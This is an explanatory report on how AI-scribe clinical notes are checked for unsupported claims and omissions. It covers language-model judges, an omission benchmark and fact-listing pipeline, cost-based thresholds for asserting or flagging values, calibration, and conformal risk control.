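For claims that lack direct support, Abridge grades severity separately from the degree of support. An error is major if most clinicians would expect it to affect care or see a real chance of substantial harm. It is moderate if some effect on care is plausible but substantial harm is unlikely, and minimal if it would have little or no effect. Separate scales make sense because a small change to a dose can be more dangerous than an invented detail.

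The company trained a model on more than 50,000 examples to assess each claim in a draft and explain its verdict. In one example, a patient says they take Prozac, then corrects this to Lexapro. The draft lists Prozac, and the model catches the error because it takes the correction into account. A second system then corrects the flagged claim, deletes it, or decides that the flag was a false alarm, before the clinician sees the note.

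Abridge reports that its system caught 97 percent of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark, compared with 82 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The white paper gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a system that flagged every sentence would catch 100 percent. The benchmark also includes claims that the company altered to make them unsupported, and these may be easier to spot than the mistakes scribes make in practice. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may not hold against current ones. The figures suggest that training on clinical examples helped, but a hospital couldn't use them to predict how many errors would remain in its notes.

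Automatic deletion could also remove a true statement if a judge wrongly decides that it lacks support, and the clinician wouldn't know that it was ever there. A pilot by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, shows one way this could happen. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report Final* describes the pilot, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and let companies try out medical AI under the regulator's supervision. Philips used a language model to write artificial radiology reports, and also tried using one to judge them. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) reports that the judge "had some limitations". Fox and colleagues describe one, which is that the judge confused omissions with a lack of support, while radiologists treated the two as different problems.

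An unsupported statement should be removed from the note, while an omission should be fixed by adding what is missing. Suppose a note of the telephone call reads "paracetamol for pain" and leaves out the ECG. If a judge reports this omission as a lack of support, the system could delete the paracetamol, which would make the note worse.

### Where does fair inference end?

In Abridge's own example of a reasonable inference, a clinician discusses continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The note records diabetes, although nobody says the word. That inference could be wrong. Most people who take metformin have diabetes, but doctors also prescribe it for prediabetes and polycystic ovary syndrome. In the California pilot, one of the errors that physicians considered potentially serious was a false statement that a patient had diabetes.

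*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by Vachhani and colleagues at the vendor Augnito, argues that most evaluations of clinical notes are far too strict. For notes from 100 consultations, the flagged rate was 35.2 percent when a language model judge accepted only what the transcript explicitly stated, and 9.1 percent when the judge also accepted paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences. Human reviewers flagged 10.4 percent.

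There is a good case against literal checking. A clinical note is supposed to interpret a conversation, not repeat phrases like "it burns when I eat" under every heading. A checker that flags a third of all claims would also waste the clinician's time. And if developers trained models to satisfy such a checker, the models might stop making important connections, such as the one between a patient's penicillin allergy and the need to avoid penicillin-based treatment.

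But the literal judge was too strict. It rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. A verification prompt in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) sets a standard between the two. It allows a different term with the same clinical meaning, such as "tachycardia" for a heart rate of 120, but not a plausible inference that goes beyond what the dialogue directly supports. The table applies all three standards to claims from a consultation about stomach pain that Vachhani and colleagues discuss. The verdicts in the middle column follow from the prompt's written rules.

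| Claim in the note | Basis in the consultation | Literal | Same meaning only | Inference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea without emesis | Nausea but no vomiting | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Takes lisinopril | Takes Zestril | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Typical symptoms, daily ibuprofen, a test for ulcer-causing bacteria | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Alert, in no acute distress | Nobody says so | Reject | Reject | Accept |
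| Consider specialist referral if symptoms persist | Nobody says so | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Family history of colorectal cancer | Nobody says so | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Vachhani and colleagues list ten claims from this consultation that the literal judge rejected and the lenient one accepted. Five were translations or brand names, which the middle standard would accept too. The fall from 35.2 to 9.1 percent therefore combines an uncontroversial correction, for translations and brand names, with a disputed one, and the paper doesn't show how much each contributed. The lenient judge could also use a medical reference database and look for evidence in any part of the consultation. It flagged a similar share of claims to the human reviewers, but that doesn't show they flagged the same claims.

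Some of the inferences it accepted are hard to defend. It passed "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. It passed the referral because guidelines recommend one, although the clinician never proposed it. By the same reasoning, it could pass "comfortable at rest" in a note of the telephone call, which is the kind of invented examination finding that Fox and colleagues found in commercial products.

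The full note shows how easily a wrong inference can go unnoticed. The patient had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note recorded this as "a 15 pack-year history". A pack-year means smoking one pack a day for a year, but nobody had asked how much the patient smoked. The note also lists peptic ulcer disease as a diagnosis, without qualification, although the clinician had named no diagnosis and had only told the patient that they needed tests.

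Stricter rules have gaps too. The prompt that takes the middle position always accepts "Not documented", on the grounds that it makes no claim about the patient. If a patient reported a penicillin allergy and the scribe wrote "allergies: not documented", the entry would pass. The prompt also gives "no prior surgeries mentioned" as an example of an explicit denial, but if nobody mentioned surgeries, the patient's surgical history is unknown.

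How strictly a checker should treat an inference depends on what the inference claims, because different claims can do different harm. Rewording what someone said adds nothing new, so a checker should accept it anywhere in the note. A diagnosis that the clinician didn't state is the software's inference, even if it fits the symptoms. The scribe can offer "possible peptic ulcer disease" for the clinician to confirm, but shouldn't record it as the clinician's conclusion. Examinations, advice and referrals are events or decisions, so the note should report them only if the source shows that they happened, however likely they are.

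## Can an automatic check find what a note leaves out?

The checks described so far mostly start from an entry in the note and look for its support in the source. If the note of the telephone call leaves out the ECG, there is no ECG entry to check. To notice the gap, a judge first has to work out from the whole conversation that the ECG belonged in the note.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, most of the judges that Fox and colleagues tested did little better than guessing when asked in general whether anything was missing from a note. The best method they found catches just over a third of notes with an omission. They designed one of the two methods that worked.

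### Gaps are harder to spot than additions

Language models also have trouble finding omissions outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the two texts, but the best model scored 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed lines and wrongly named ones.

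When the researchers inserted stray lines into the poems instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested found nearly all of them, scoring about 99.5. The same three models had scored between 30.2 and 73.5 at finding deleted lines.

Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss deleted lines because their attention mechanism works by weighing each part of the input, and a deleted line leaves nothing to weigh. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker also shows the model where to look. An AI scribe can't rely on such markers, because software that could place one would already have found the gap. The models tested date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

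Models show a similar imbalance when they review a list of acceptable answers. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), they caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. This imbalance was not much smaller in larger models, and neither was the gap between their scores for judging items and for listing them. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, their judging score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and their listing score rose from 0.26 to 0.48.

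### Building notes with a known gap

To test whether a judge catches omissions, researchers need notes in which they know what is missing. Public research collections pair consultations with clinicians' notes, but these notes may not be reliable enough to use as an answer key. When Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of them with their transcripts, it found at least one important discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 in the UK notes and 7.1 in the US ones.

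More than half of the discrepancies in the UK notes were missing facts. In others, the note left out the clinician's doubt, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. These discrepancies make the notes unsuitable as an answer key, because a judge that correctly reported a missing fact would be marked wrong. They don't show that the clinicians wrote bad notes, since the reviewing model was strict and the UK notes were brief by design.

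The researchers built their key from the transcripts instead:

1. A model lists the facts that a complete note should contain, each with a supporting quote. It sees the transcript but no note.
2. Three more model checks ask whether the transcript supports each fact, whether the fact matters, and whether anything came from outside the transcript. The researchers discard a list that still has serious problems after one revision.
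3. A model corrects the clinician's note to match the list, which produces a "clean" note.
4. A model makes a flawed copy of the clean note by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one statement. Models from two companies check the removals.

The first step worked well on consultations the team had scripted. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts the scriptwriters had listed.

Removing a fact from a clinical note was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 71 passed the checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers therefore also made pairs in which part of the fact, or a full restatement of it, remains elsewhere in the note.

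The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, of which 298 have an omission and 202 have a commission error. The main results use 495 of them, including 293 with an omission. Each missing fact is graded for importance, and counts as *critical* if losing it could plausibly change the patient's care or create a safety risk.

### Close to guessing

The study scores judges in two ways. One is *paired discrimination*, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. One judge scored the flawed note lower in 27 percent of the omission pairs and scored both notes the same in 63 percent, so its result was 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

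A clinic has no clean version of a flawed note to compare it with, so *single-note detection* is the more practical measure. This is the share of flawed notes that the judge flags when it sees each note alone. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean notes it flags. The researchers call a judge usable if it flags flawed notes more often than chance would explain and flags no more than 10 percent of clean ones.

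They tested eight versions of a judge, all based on the same GPT model. The versions differed in whether the prompt asked only about unsupported content or also about missing content, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. The table shows four of these versions.

| Judge | Paired, commission errors | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
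|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Missing content too, yes or no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Missing content too, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Missing content too, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight versions, the paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on commission errors and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. None of the versions was usable on single notes. The version that flagged 40.3 percent of the notes with an omission also flagged nearly a third of the clean ones, and the difference between 8.3 percent in the last row and 6.5 percent could be due to chance. Human reviewers may not have this imbalance. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians missed planted omissions about as often as planted errors.

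DeLucia, Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found much the same on another task. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), they asked three models whether chatbot answers to medical questions left out important information. The chance that a model would rank an incomplete answer below a complete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing would again give 0.5. To catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90 percent of all answers.

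An automatic judge can correctly call an answer incomplete but misidentify what is missing. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6 percent of cases. This figure is approximate because another model, GPT-5 Mini, compared their explanations. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice about when to stop exercising and seek care. Software that rewrote the answer using the judge's output would have left out the clinician's warning.

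Fox and colleagues' finding that open questions don't work on single notes applies to the GPT model and may not hold for others. When they repeated two of their eight tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the imbalance remained, at 0.96 against 0.68 for the version that scored missing content. But when asked a single open question, Gemini flagged 19.9 percent of the notes with an omission and only 2.1 percent of the clean ones, which is usable by the researchers' definition. Gemini can't run without some reasoning before it answers, while the GPT model ran with none, so the test can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the reasoning.

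### Remedies that changed little

Asking about missing content, using a score and combining eight answers all helped a little. Together they raised the GPT model's paired score on omissions from 0.500 to 0.634, but they mostly made the judge flag more notes of both kinds or fewer of both.

The researchers also tried rewording the prompt of a judge that their company, Composo, uses in its own product. The prompt includes a line stating that omissions are not errors. When they deleted that line, detection fell from 16.4 to 13.1 percent. When they added an instruction to report clinically significant omissions, detection rose to 25.6 percent. This was an improvement, because the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1 percent throughout, but that rate was still above the 10 percent limit.

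Next they used software to search for a better prompt. The method, GEPA, runs a prompt on examples, has a model study the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that score better. In one search, the winning prompt gained 5.2 percentage points on the consultations used to select it but scored 2.3 points below the original on new ones, so the apparent gain was probably luck.

A more useful result came from an earlier search, whose winning prompt told the model to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The researchers almost missed this because the search had run every prompt with no reasoning and a short answer limit, which left the model no room to follow the instruction. When they gave it room, the prompt's paired score on unseen consultations rose from 0.546 to 0.669.

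A plain prompt with the same extra room reached 0.670, so the instruction to list facts doesn't explain the gain in the paired score. The rewritten prompt also gave nearly every clean note a perfect 10, so any lower score could serve as a flag, but nobody checked whether the plain prompt would do the same.

### Listing the facts first

Before this study, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) had already replaced "is anything missing?" with a list of smaller questions in *MED-OMIT*. They used GPT-4 to list the facts in a consultation and check whether a summary of the patient's history included each one. A good summary leaves some facts out, so they gave each missing fact a weight of 1 if critical, 0.5 if important and 0.1 otherwise. They also gave extra weight to a fact that was the only evidence for or against a possible diagnosis.

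One of their patients had fatigue and dizziness. A summary lost a full point for leaving out her low haemoglobin and 0.1 for leaving out her trip to Vermont. But the weights depend on what the doctor is considering, and the trip could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

Three doctors reviewed 330 of the facts. They agreed with GPT-4 80 percent of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3 percent of the time on its importance. The second figure may be inflated because the doctors saw GPT-4's importance rating before giving their own. Schumacher and colleagues at Curai Health used the method to compare models and didn't test how often it would raise a false alarm on a complete summary.

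The question-based check by Raha and colleagues can also look for omissions if the model writes its questions from the source and answers them from the note. But its ten questions would cover few of the facts in a consultation, and the researchers compared the method with human judgements only on translations and news summaries.

Fox and colleagues built a more thorough version, which they call a pipeline:

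1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The average was about 39.
2. A second pass removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the importance of the rest.
3. For each remaining fact, a model decides whether the note records it fully, partly or not at all. Another pass looks again at any fact reported absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

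For the telephone call, the list should include "reception to arrange an ECG". The model in step 3 then has a specific item to look for, much as it would when checking an invented entry.

The rule in step 4 matters because one missing fact barely changes a note's average coverage. If a note lacks one fact out of 38, its coverage falls by less than 3 percentage points, and clean notes vary by about that much. On notes set aside for testing, a threshold on average coverage detected 7.6 percent of omissions, with false alarms on 2.1 percent of clean notes. Using the same verdicts, the rule detected 20.6 percent of omissions with the same false-alarm rate.

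On the full benchmark, the pipeline flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and 2.7 percent of the clean ones. The prompt that GEPA found does the listing and checking in a single call. When two of three runs had to score a note below 10 to flag it, this prompt flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of the clean ones. Both methods did better on critical omissions, at 39.7 percent for the pipeline and 58.9 percent for the single call.

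The paper puts the cost of the pipeline at 45 cents a note and the single call at about 5 cents. The pipeline's flags are more informative because they include the missing fact and a quote from the transcript, so the clinician can go straight to, say, an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. The single call returns only a score, so the clinician has to search the whole note. But the pipeline may overstate how urgent its flags are. Fox re-graded ten of the flagged facts without seeing the model's grades and judged only one critical. After reading the model's reasons, Fox judged six critical and all ten worth recording.

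Making the pipeline more sensitive causes too many false alarms. If it also flags missing facts of medium importance, it detects 59.0 percent of omissions but flags 35.7 percent of clean notes, because good notes leave out minor facts.

A further experiment helps explain why the pipeline works. Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts, but still asking for one overall score, raised its paired score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the gain, and the separate verdicts for most of the rest.

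The pipeline can't replace a check for invented content. Its coverage score reached only 0.661 on commission errors, because adding a false sentence doesn't remove any fact from the list. The single call reached 0.978.

### What 1,000 notes would look like

Suppose 180 of 1,000 notes have an omission, which matches the 18 percent the California physicians reported. The table applies the measured rates to these notes. The last three rows use rates from real notes written by the three commercial scribes in the census.

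| Method and source of its rates | Omissions flagged | Omissions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, benchmark | 44 | 136 | 22 |
| Single call, benchmark | 66 | 114 | 51 |
| Pipeline, commercial notes | 93 | 87 | 184 |
| Single call, commercial notes | 153 | 27 | 362 |
| Single call, commercial notes, new threshold | 58 | 122 | 43 |

At the benchmark's rates, two out of three of the pipeline's flags would be right, compared with just over half of the single call's. A clinician could act on a flag but couldn't assume that an unflagged note was complete, because 136 of the 934 notes that the pipeline passed would still have an omission. That rate of 14.5 percent is only slightly lower than the 18 percent before the check.

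The benchmark's false-alarm rates look optimistic compared with those on commercial notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 87 commercial notes with a verified omission and 174 in which the census had found no errors. The pipeline flagged 51.7 percent of the notes with omissions and 22.4 percent of the others, while the single call flagged 85.1 and 44.2 percent. Real notes leave out more. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 facts missing from each, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark, where the researchers had removed a single fact.

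Some of those false alarms may be real omissions, because the census counted only errors that were hard to dispute. The pipeline flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission, and in 34 of them a fact it named appeared to match the verified one, judging by the overlap in wording.

Changing the single call's threshold to flag only scores below 8 brought detection to 32.2 percent and false alarms to 5.2 percent. The researchers chose this threshold using the same notes they tested it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30 to 71 percent across the three products. A hospital would need to set the threshold using notes from its own scribe.

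### When the fact survives somewhere else

Both methods fail when the note omits the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. Suppose a patient reports a penicillin allergy, the note has nothing under "Allergies", and the plan lists a different antibiotic "because of penicillin allergy". A model that searches the whole note for the allergy will find it and report that nothing is missing.

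The benchmark has 57 omissions of this kind. The pipeline flagged none of them and the single call flagged 4, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. Excluding these omissions raises detection to 30.5 percent for the pipeline and 44.1 percent for the single call.

Whether these count as omissions is debatable, since the information is still in the note. In 37 of the 61 cases the researchers built, it was in the assessment or plan, where someone reading the whole note would probably see it. But in 55 of the 61, it was under a different heading from the statement they removed. A prescriber who looks only under "Allergies" would miss the penicillin allergy, and so would software that reads only that field.

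Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, so that a fact in the wrong section counts as misplaced instead of present. They haven't tested this. The check would need rules about where each fact belongs, and clinicians don't always agree about that.

### Does the benchmark favour the pipeline?

The pipeline lists facts from the transcript and checks them against the note. The researchers built the benchmark the same way, using the same model to list the facts. The pipeline might therefore do well because its method matches the benchmark's, rather than because it finds what a clinician would miss.

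One of the researchers' replies to this objection is that a simpler fact-listing method, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, scored 0.801 on the same omissions, slightly above the two-step pipeline's 0.786. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one prompt or model, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the simpler method also lists facts from the transcript.

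They also cite the physician's judgment of ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which verdict came from which system, and agreed with the pipeline all ten times. But the physician, Fox, designed the study, and ten disagreements can't show how either system performs on ordinary notes.

DeLucia and colleagues confirm that judges are poor at open questions about completeness, but they had less success with checklists. When a model wrote its own checklist for each medical question, the judges still did no better than chance, scoring 0.50 to 0.51. Checklists may help only when the model can draw the facts from a source, such as a consultation transcript. A patient's question doesn't specify what a good answer should contain, so the model has to decide for itself what matters.

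Composo's commercial interest is a reason for caution, though its own production judge also did badly, with a paired score of 0.518 on omissions. The researchers have published the benchmark, the prompts and the judges' verdicts on it, so others can repeat the main tests. They withheld the text of the commercial notes, so the results on those notes are harder to check.

The larger gap is that no independent clinician has judged which omissions matter. For commission errors, the researchers could test their best ordinary judge on mistakes that outside physicians had labelled, and it scored 0.83, but they had no such labels for omissions. The benchmark shows whether a fact from the transcript reached the note, but a concise note can properly leave some facts out. The notes also have no coded fields, so the study can't show whether these methods would detect an allergy that appears in the prose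 but is missing from the coded list that prescribing software reads.

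## When should a system assert a value, flag it or leave it blank?

A genuine quote can mislead and a judge can be wrong, so the checks described so far can't make a system certain of any value. The system can assert the value, show it with a flag, or leave the field blank. The best choice depends on how likely the value is to be right and how serious each possible mistake would be.

### Putting a cost on each mistake

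Let *p* be the chance that a value is right. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong entry that stays in the record, *B* the cost of a blank, and *F* the cost of a flag, which is mostly the clinician's time. Let *r* be the chance that review fixes a flagged error. The expected costs are:

- Assert: (1 − *p*)*W*. This assumes that nobody catches an error without a flag.
- Flag: *F* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*W*. The clinician spends the time either way, and some errors survive.
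- Leave blank: *B*.

Asserting a value has a lower expected loss than flagging it when 1 − *p* is below *F*/(*rW*). Flagging has a lower expected loss than leaving the field blank when 1 − *p* is below (*B* − *F*)/((1 − *r*)*W*).

Suppose *W* = 100, *B* = 10, *F* = 2 and *r* = 0.8. The system should assert values with *p* above 0.975, flag those from 0.6 to 0.975, and leave the field blank below 0.6. If review fixes only a third of flagged errors, the flagging range narrows to about 0.88–0.94.

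| *p* | Assert | Flag, *r* = 0.8 | Flag, *r* = 1/3 | Blank | Cheapest, *r* = 0.8 | Cheapest, *r* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 10 | Assert | Assert |
| 0.95 | 5 | 3 | 5.3 | 10 | Flag | Assert |
| 0.90 | 10 | 4 | 8.7 | 10 | Flag | Flag |
| 0.80 | 20 | 6 | 15.3 | 10 | Flag | Blank |
| 0.50 | 50 | 12 | 35.3 | 10 | Blank | Blank |

With these numbers, flagging has no benefit when *r* is *F*/*B* = 0.2 or lower. The system should then assert a value when its confidence is above 0.9 and otherwise leave the field blank. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule rewards the same choice at a threshold of 0.9.

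The penalties are invented, and they should differ between fields. For an allergy, *W* might be 1,000 and *B* 50. If *F* is 2 and *r* is 0.8, the system should assert only above a probability of 0.9975 and flag from 0.76 up to that point. For sleep quality, *W* might be 5 and *B* 1. *F* would then be larger than *B*, so the system should never flag, and it should assert anything above 0.8. Penalties can also differ within a field, since wrongly recording "no known allergies" harms patients in a different way from wrongly recording an aspirin allergy.

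A system can also leave the field blank and flag the gap, as the careful draft of the telephone call does for the inaudible allergy reply. If clinicians fill flagged gaps as reliably and as quickly as they fix flagged errors, the expected loss is *F* + (1 − *r*)*B*, or 4 in the first example. That is less than the loss from a silent blank at any *p*, and less than the loss from a flagged value when *p* is below 0.9. A silent blank is better only for fields like sleep quality, where the missing fact isn't worth the interruption.

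The formulas treat *F* and *r* as fixed, but a clinician will probably give each flag less attention when a note has thirty than when it has two.

Developers often choose a confidence threshold without considering how much harm each kind of mistake would do. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a common method that tries every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes, counting a wrong answer and a needless abstention as one mistake each. If the confidence scores are accurate, this puts the threshold at about 0.5, so the system would assert an allergy status that was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

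### Where the probability comes from

The rule needs a value for *p*, and a language model doesn't supply a dependable one. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) groups the ways of estimating it into three types:

- **Token probabilities.** A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Software can combine these into a score for the whole value.
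- **Repeated sampling.** The system asks the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree.
- **Stated confidence.** The system asks the model how sure it is. A variant asks whether the answer is true or false and uses the probability of the token "True".

*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) compares ways to estimate a model's confidence on a task that resembles filling in a medical record. Models extracted up to 55 fields from invoices and got 26 percent of the fields wrong. The paper measures the chance that a method scores a correct value higher than an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. Token probabilities scored 0.705, stated confidence 0.692, and agreement across five samples 0.744, though sampling took five times the compute of a single answer. At any practical threshold, the system accepted every value when it relied on token probabilities.

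The paper attributes many errors to problems the model can't detect, such as unreadable source material. An AI scribe has the same weakness. If the speech recogniser turns noise into "aspirin", the language model can assign high confidence to an aspirin allergy, and it will probably produce the same entry each time it runs on that transcript.

On hard questions, the three types of score are weaker still. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement between samples had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the true-or-false variant. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. The paper concludes that no single score is reliable enough for deciding when to abstain.

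Missing evidence may not lower a model's confidence much. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), removing key details from medical exam questions changed the models' uncertainty far less than adding an option to abstain did. This is another reason to give every field an "unknown" value instead of relying on a low confidence score to reveal missing evidence.

### Why a score needs calibration

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the values are right, so about 90 percent of values with a score of 0.9 should be correct. The cost rule fails without calibration, because values that just meet a threshold of 0.975 might be right only 80 percent of the time.

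In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) found that the same model can be too cautious on one kind of document and too confident on another. They used GPT-4.1 to extract drugs, conditions and other items from 1,000 US drug labels, and findings from 100 chest X-ray reports. They scored each item with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which drops more than an ordinary average when one token has a low probability. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30 have an ordinary average of 0.76 but a geometric mean of 0.67.

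GPT-4.1's confidence scores were lower than its accuracy on most sections of the drug labels, but too high on the X-ray reports. The worst category was findings that the radiologist had hedged with phrases such as "cannot exclude". Only 30.5 percent of the items that GPT-4.1 put in this category were correct, and its scores were off by more than 0.5 on average. Consultations are full of similar hedging, as when a clinician suggests a treatment and then changes their mind.

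Shrestha and Kim then looked for a threshold at which no more than 10 percent of the accepted X-ray findings would be wrong. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick were about equally good at extraction, but the threshold sent 59.3 percent of GPT-4.1's findings to human review and only 19.6 percent of Llama's. Llama's scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. No threshold met a 5 percent target for either model, so every finding would have gone to review.

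Even at the 10 percent target, 12.4 percent of the findings the method accepted from GPT-4.1 were wrong, as were 13.0 percent of those from Llama. This is probably because the researchers chose the lowest threshold that met the target on their calibration data, without allowing for chance. Earlier, *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data* (Kim, Foty and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar approach to 10,000 visits at 898 clinical practices and also found that the models' scores were miscalibrated.

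### A threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal risk control* accounts for chance when choosing a threshold. It tries thresholds on documents whose errors are already known and keeps one that limits how often errors will get past it in new documents of the same kind. The scores only have to rank doubtful values below sound ones well enough to be useful, so they don't need to be calibrated.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that adds two kinds of mark to AI-written medical summaries without changing their text. It flags summary sentences that may be unsupported, and it highlights source sentences that may be important and missing from the summary.

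To find unsupported sentences, GPT-5 mini rates each sentence of the note five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The average is the sentence's support score. CARE flags every sentence with a score at or below a threshold, λ. A document counts as a *miss* if CARE fails to flag even one unsupported sentence. Labels from GPT-5, a larger model, determine which sentences count as unsupported.

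With *n* calibration documents and a target miss rate of α, CARE uses the lowest λ for which

(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

For consultations, Bedi and colleagues had 86 calibration documents and a target of 15 percent. The threshold can allow at most 12 misses, because (misses + 1)/(86 + 1) can't exceed 15 percent. A thirteenth miss would bring it to 14/87, or 16.1 percent.

The guarantee comes from ranking documents by the threshold each one needs. To avoid a miss, the threshold λ must be at least as high as the highest support score among a document's unsupported sentences. If a note of a telephone call contains the unsupported sentences "chest clear" and "ECG performed today", with scores of 0.2 and 0.6, it needs a λ of at least 0.6. If a new document comes from the same population as the 86 calibration documents, it is equally likely to have any of the 87 ranks. It becomes a miss only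 if the threshold it needs is among the 13 highest, which has a probability of 13/87, or 14.9 percent.

The added 1 in the formula stands for the new document, which might be a miss. It makes little difference with 86 documents, but with five or fewer the formula can't meet a 15 percent target, because the added 1 alone contributes at least 1/6, or about 17 percent.

### Omissions need two thresholds

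A source sentence is worth showing to the clinician if it is important and the note doesn't cover it. GPT-5 mini therefore scores each source sentence for importance and for how completely the note leaves it out. CARE highlights the sentence only if both scores reach their thresholds. The aim here is to control the average share of a document's true omissions that CARE fails to highlight.

Choosing the importance threshold first and then adding the second gate to shorten the list is simpler, but it invalidates the original guarantee because the second gate can also remove true omissions. When Bedi and colleagues tried this, the average share of missed omissions rose to between 18.8 and 49.8 percent, above the 15 percent target on all five datasets.

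CARE chooses the two thresholds together instead:

1. It lists 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, from those that highlight almost everything to those that highlight very little.
2. It tests each pair on the calibration documents and asks whether the results are good enough to rule out a true miss rate above 15 percent, with 95 percent confidence.
3. It stops at the first pair that fails.
4. From the pairs that passed, it uses the one that gives the clinician the fewest sentences to read.

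If no pair passes, CARE highlights the whole source. This always happens with fewer than 19 calibration documents. Even a perfect result on 18 wouldn't be enough to pass, because 0.85 to the power of 18 is just above 0.05.

With an importance threshold alone, CARE would highlight 57.3 percent of the sentences in a consultation, including many that the note already covers. Adding the second gate cuts this to 29.3 percent, which leaves much less to read.

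### How much the clinician has to read

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five kinds of document, using drafts by Llama 3.3 70B. They set a target of 15 percent for both kinds of error. The table gives averages over 100 random splits into calibration and test documents.

| Source | Note sentences flagged | Documents with an unflagged unsupported sentence | Source sentences highlighted | Omissions not highlighted |
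|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 13.7% | 12.2% | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Hospital stays | 13.5% | 12.5% | 62.0% | 10.4% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 24.4% | 5.7% | 26.4% | 2.0% |
| All notes from a hospital admission | 22.6% | 12.8% | 65.7% | 9.1% |
| Research articles | 7.7% | 6.8% | 72.2% | 7.4% |

CARE met both targets on all five. For a consultation, the clinician would check about 4 sentences of the note and 15 of the 52 source sentences. For a full hospital admission, they would still have to read about 236 of the 359 source sentences.

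Most of CARE's marks are false alarms. In the consultation notes, 4.4 percent of sentences were unsupported and CARE caught 87.5 percent of them, so about seven in ten of its flags must have been on supported sentences. Its highlights for omissions were probably even less precise. In 15 consultations that clinicians also labelled, GPT-5 marked only 27 of 826 source sentences (about 3 percent) as important and missing, while CARE highlights 29.3 percent of a typical consultation.

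The paper includes one complete example, a visit by a 58-year-old man with heart failure. CARE flagged 6 of the 33 sentences in the note, and two of those were unsupported, including an instruction to monitor his blood pressure. CARE also highlighted 6 of the 38 turns in the conversation. The note had omitted two of them, including the doctor's remark that the patient had no vision problems, and already covered the other four. Twelve items is a manageable number to check, but neither omission sounds urgent.

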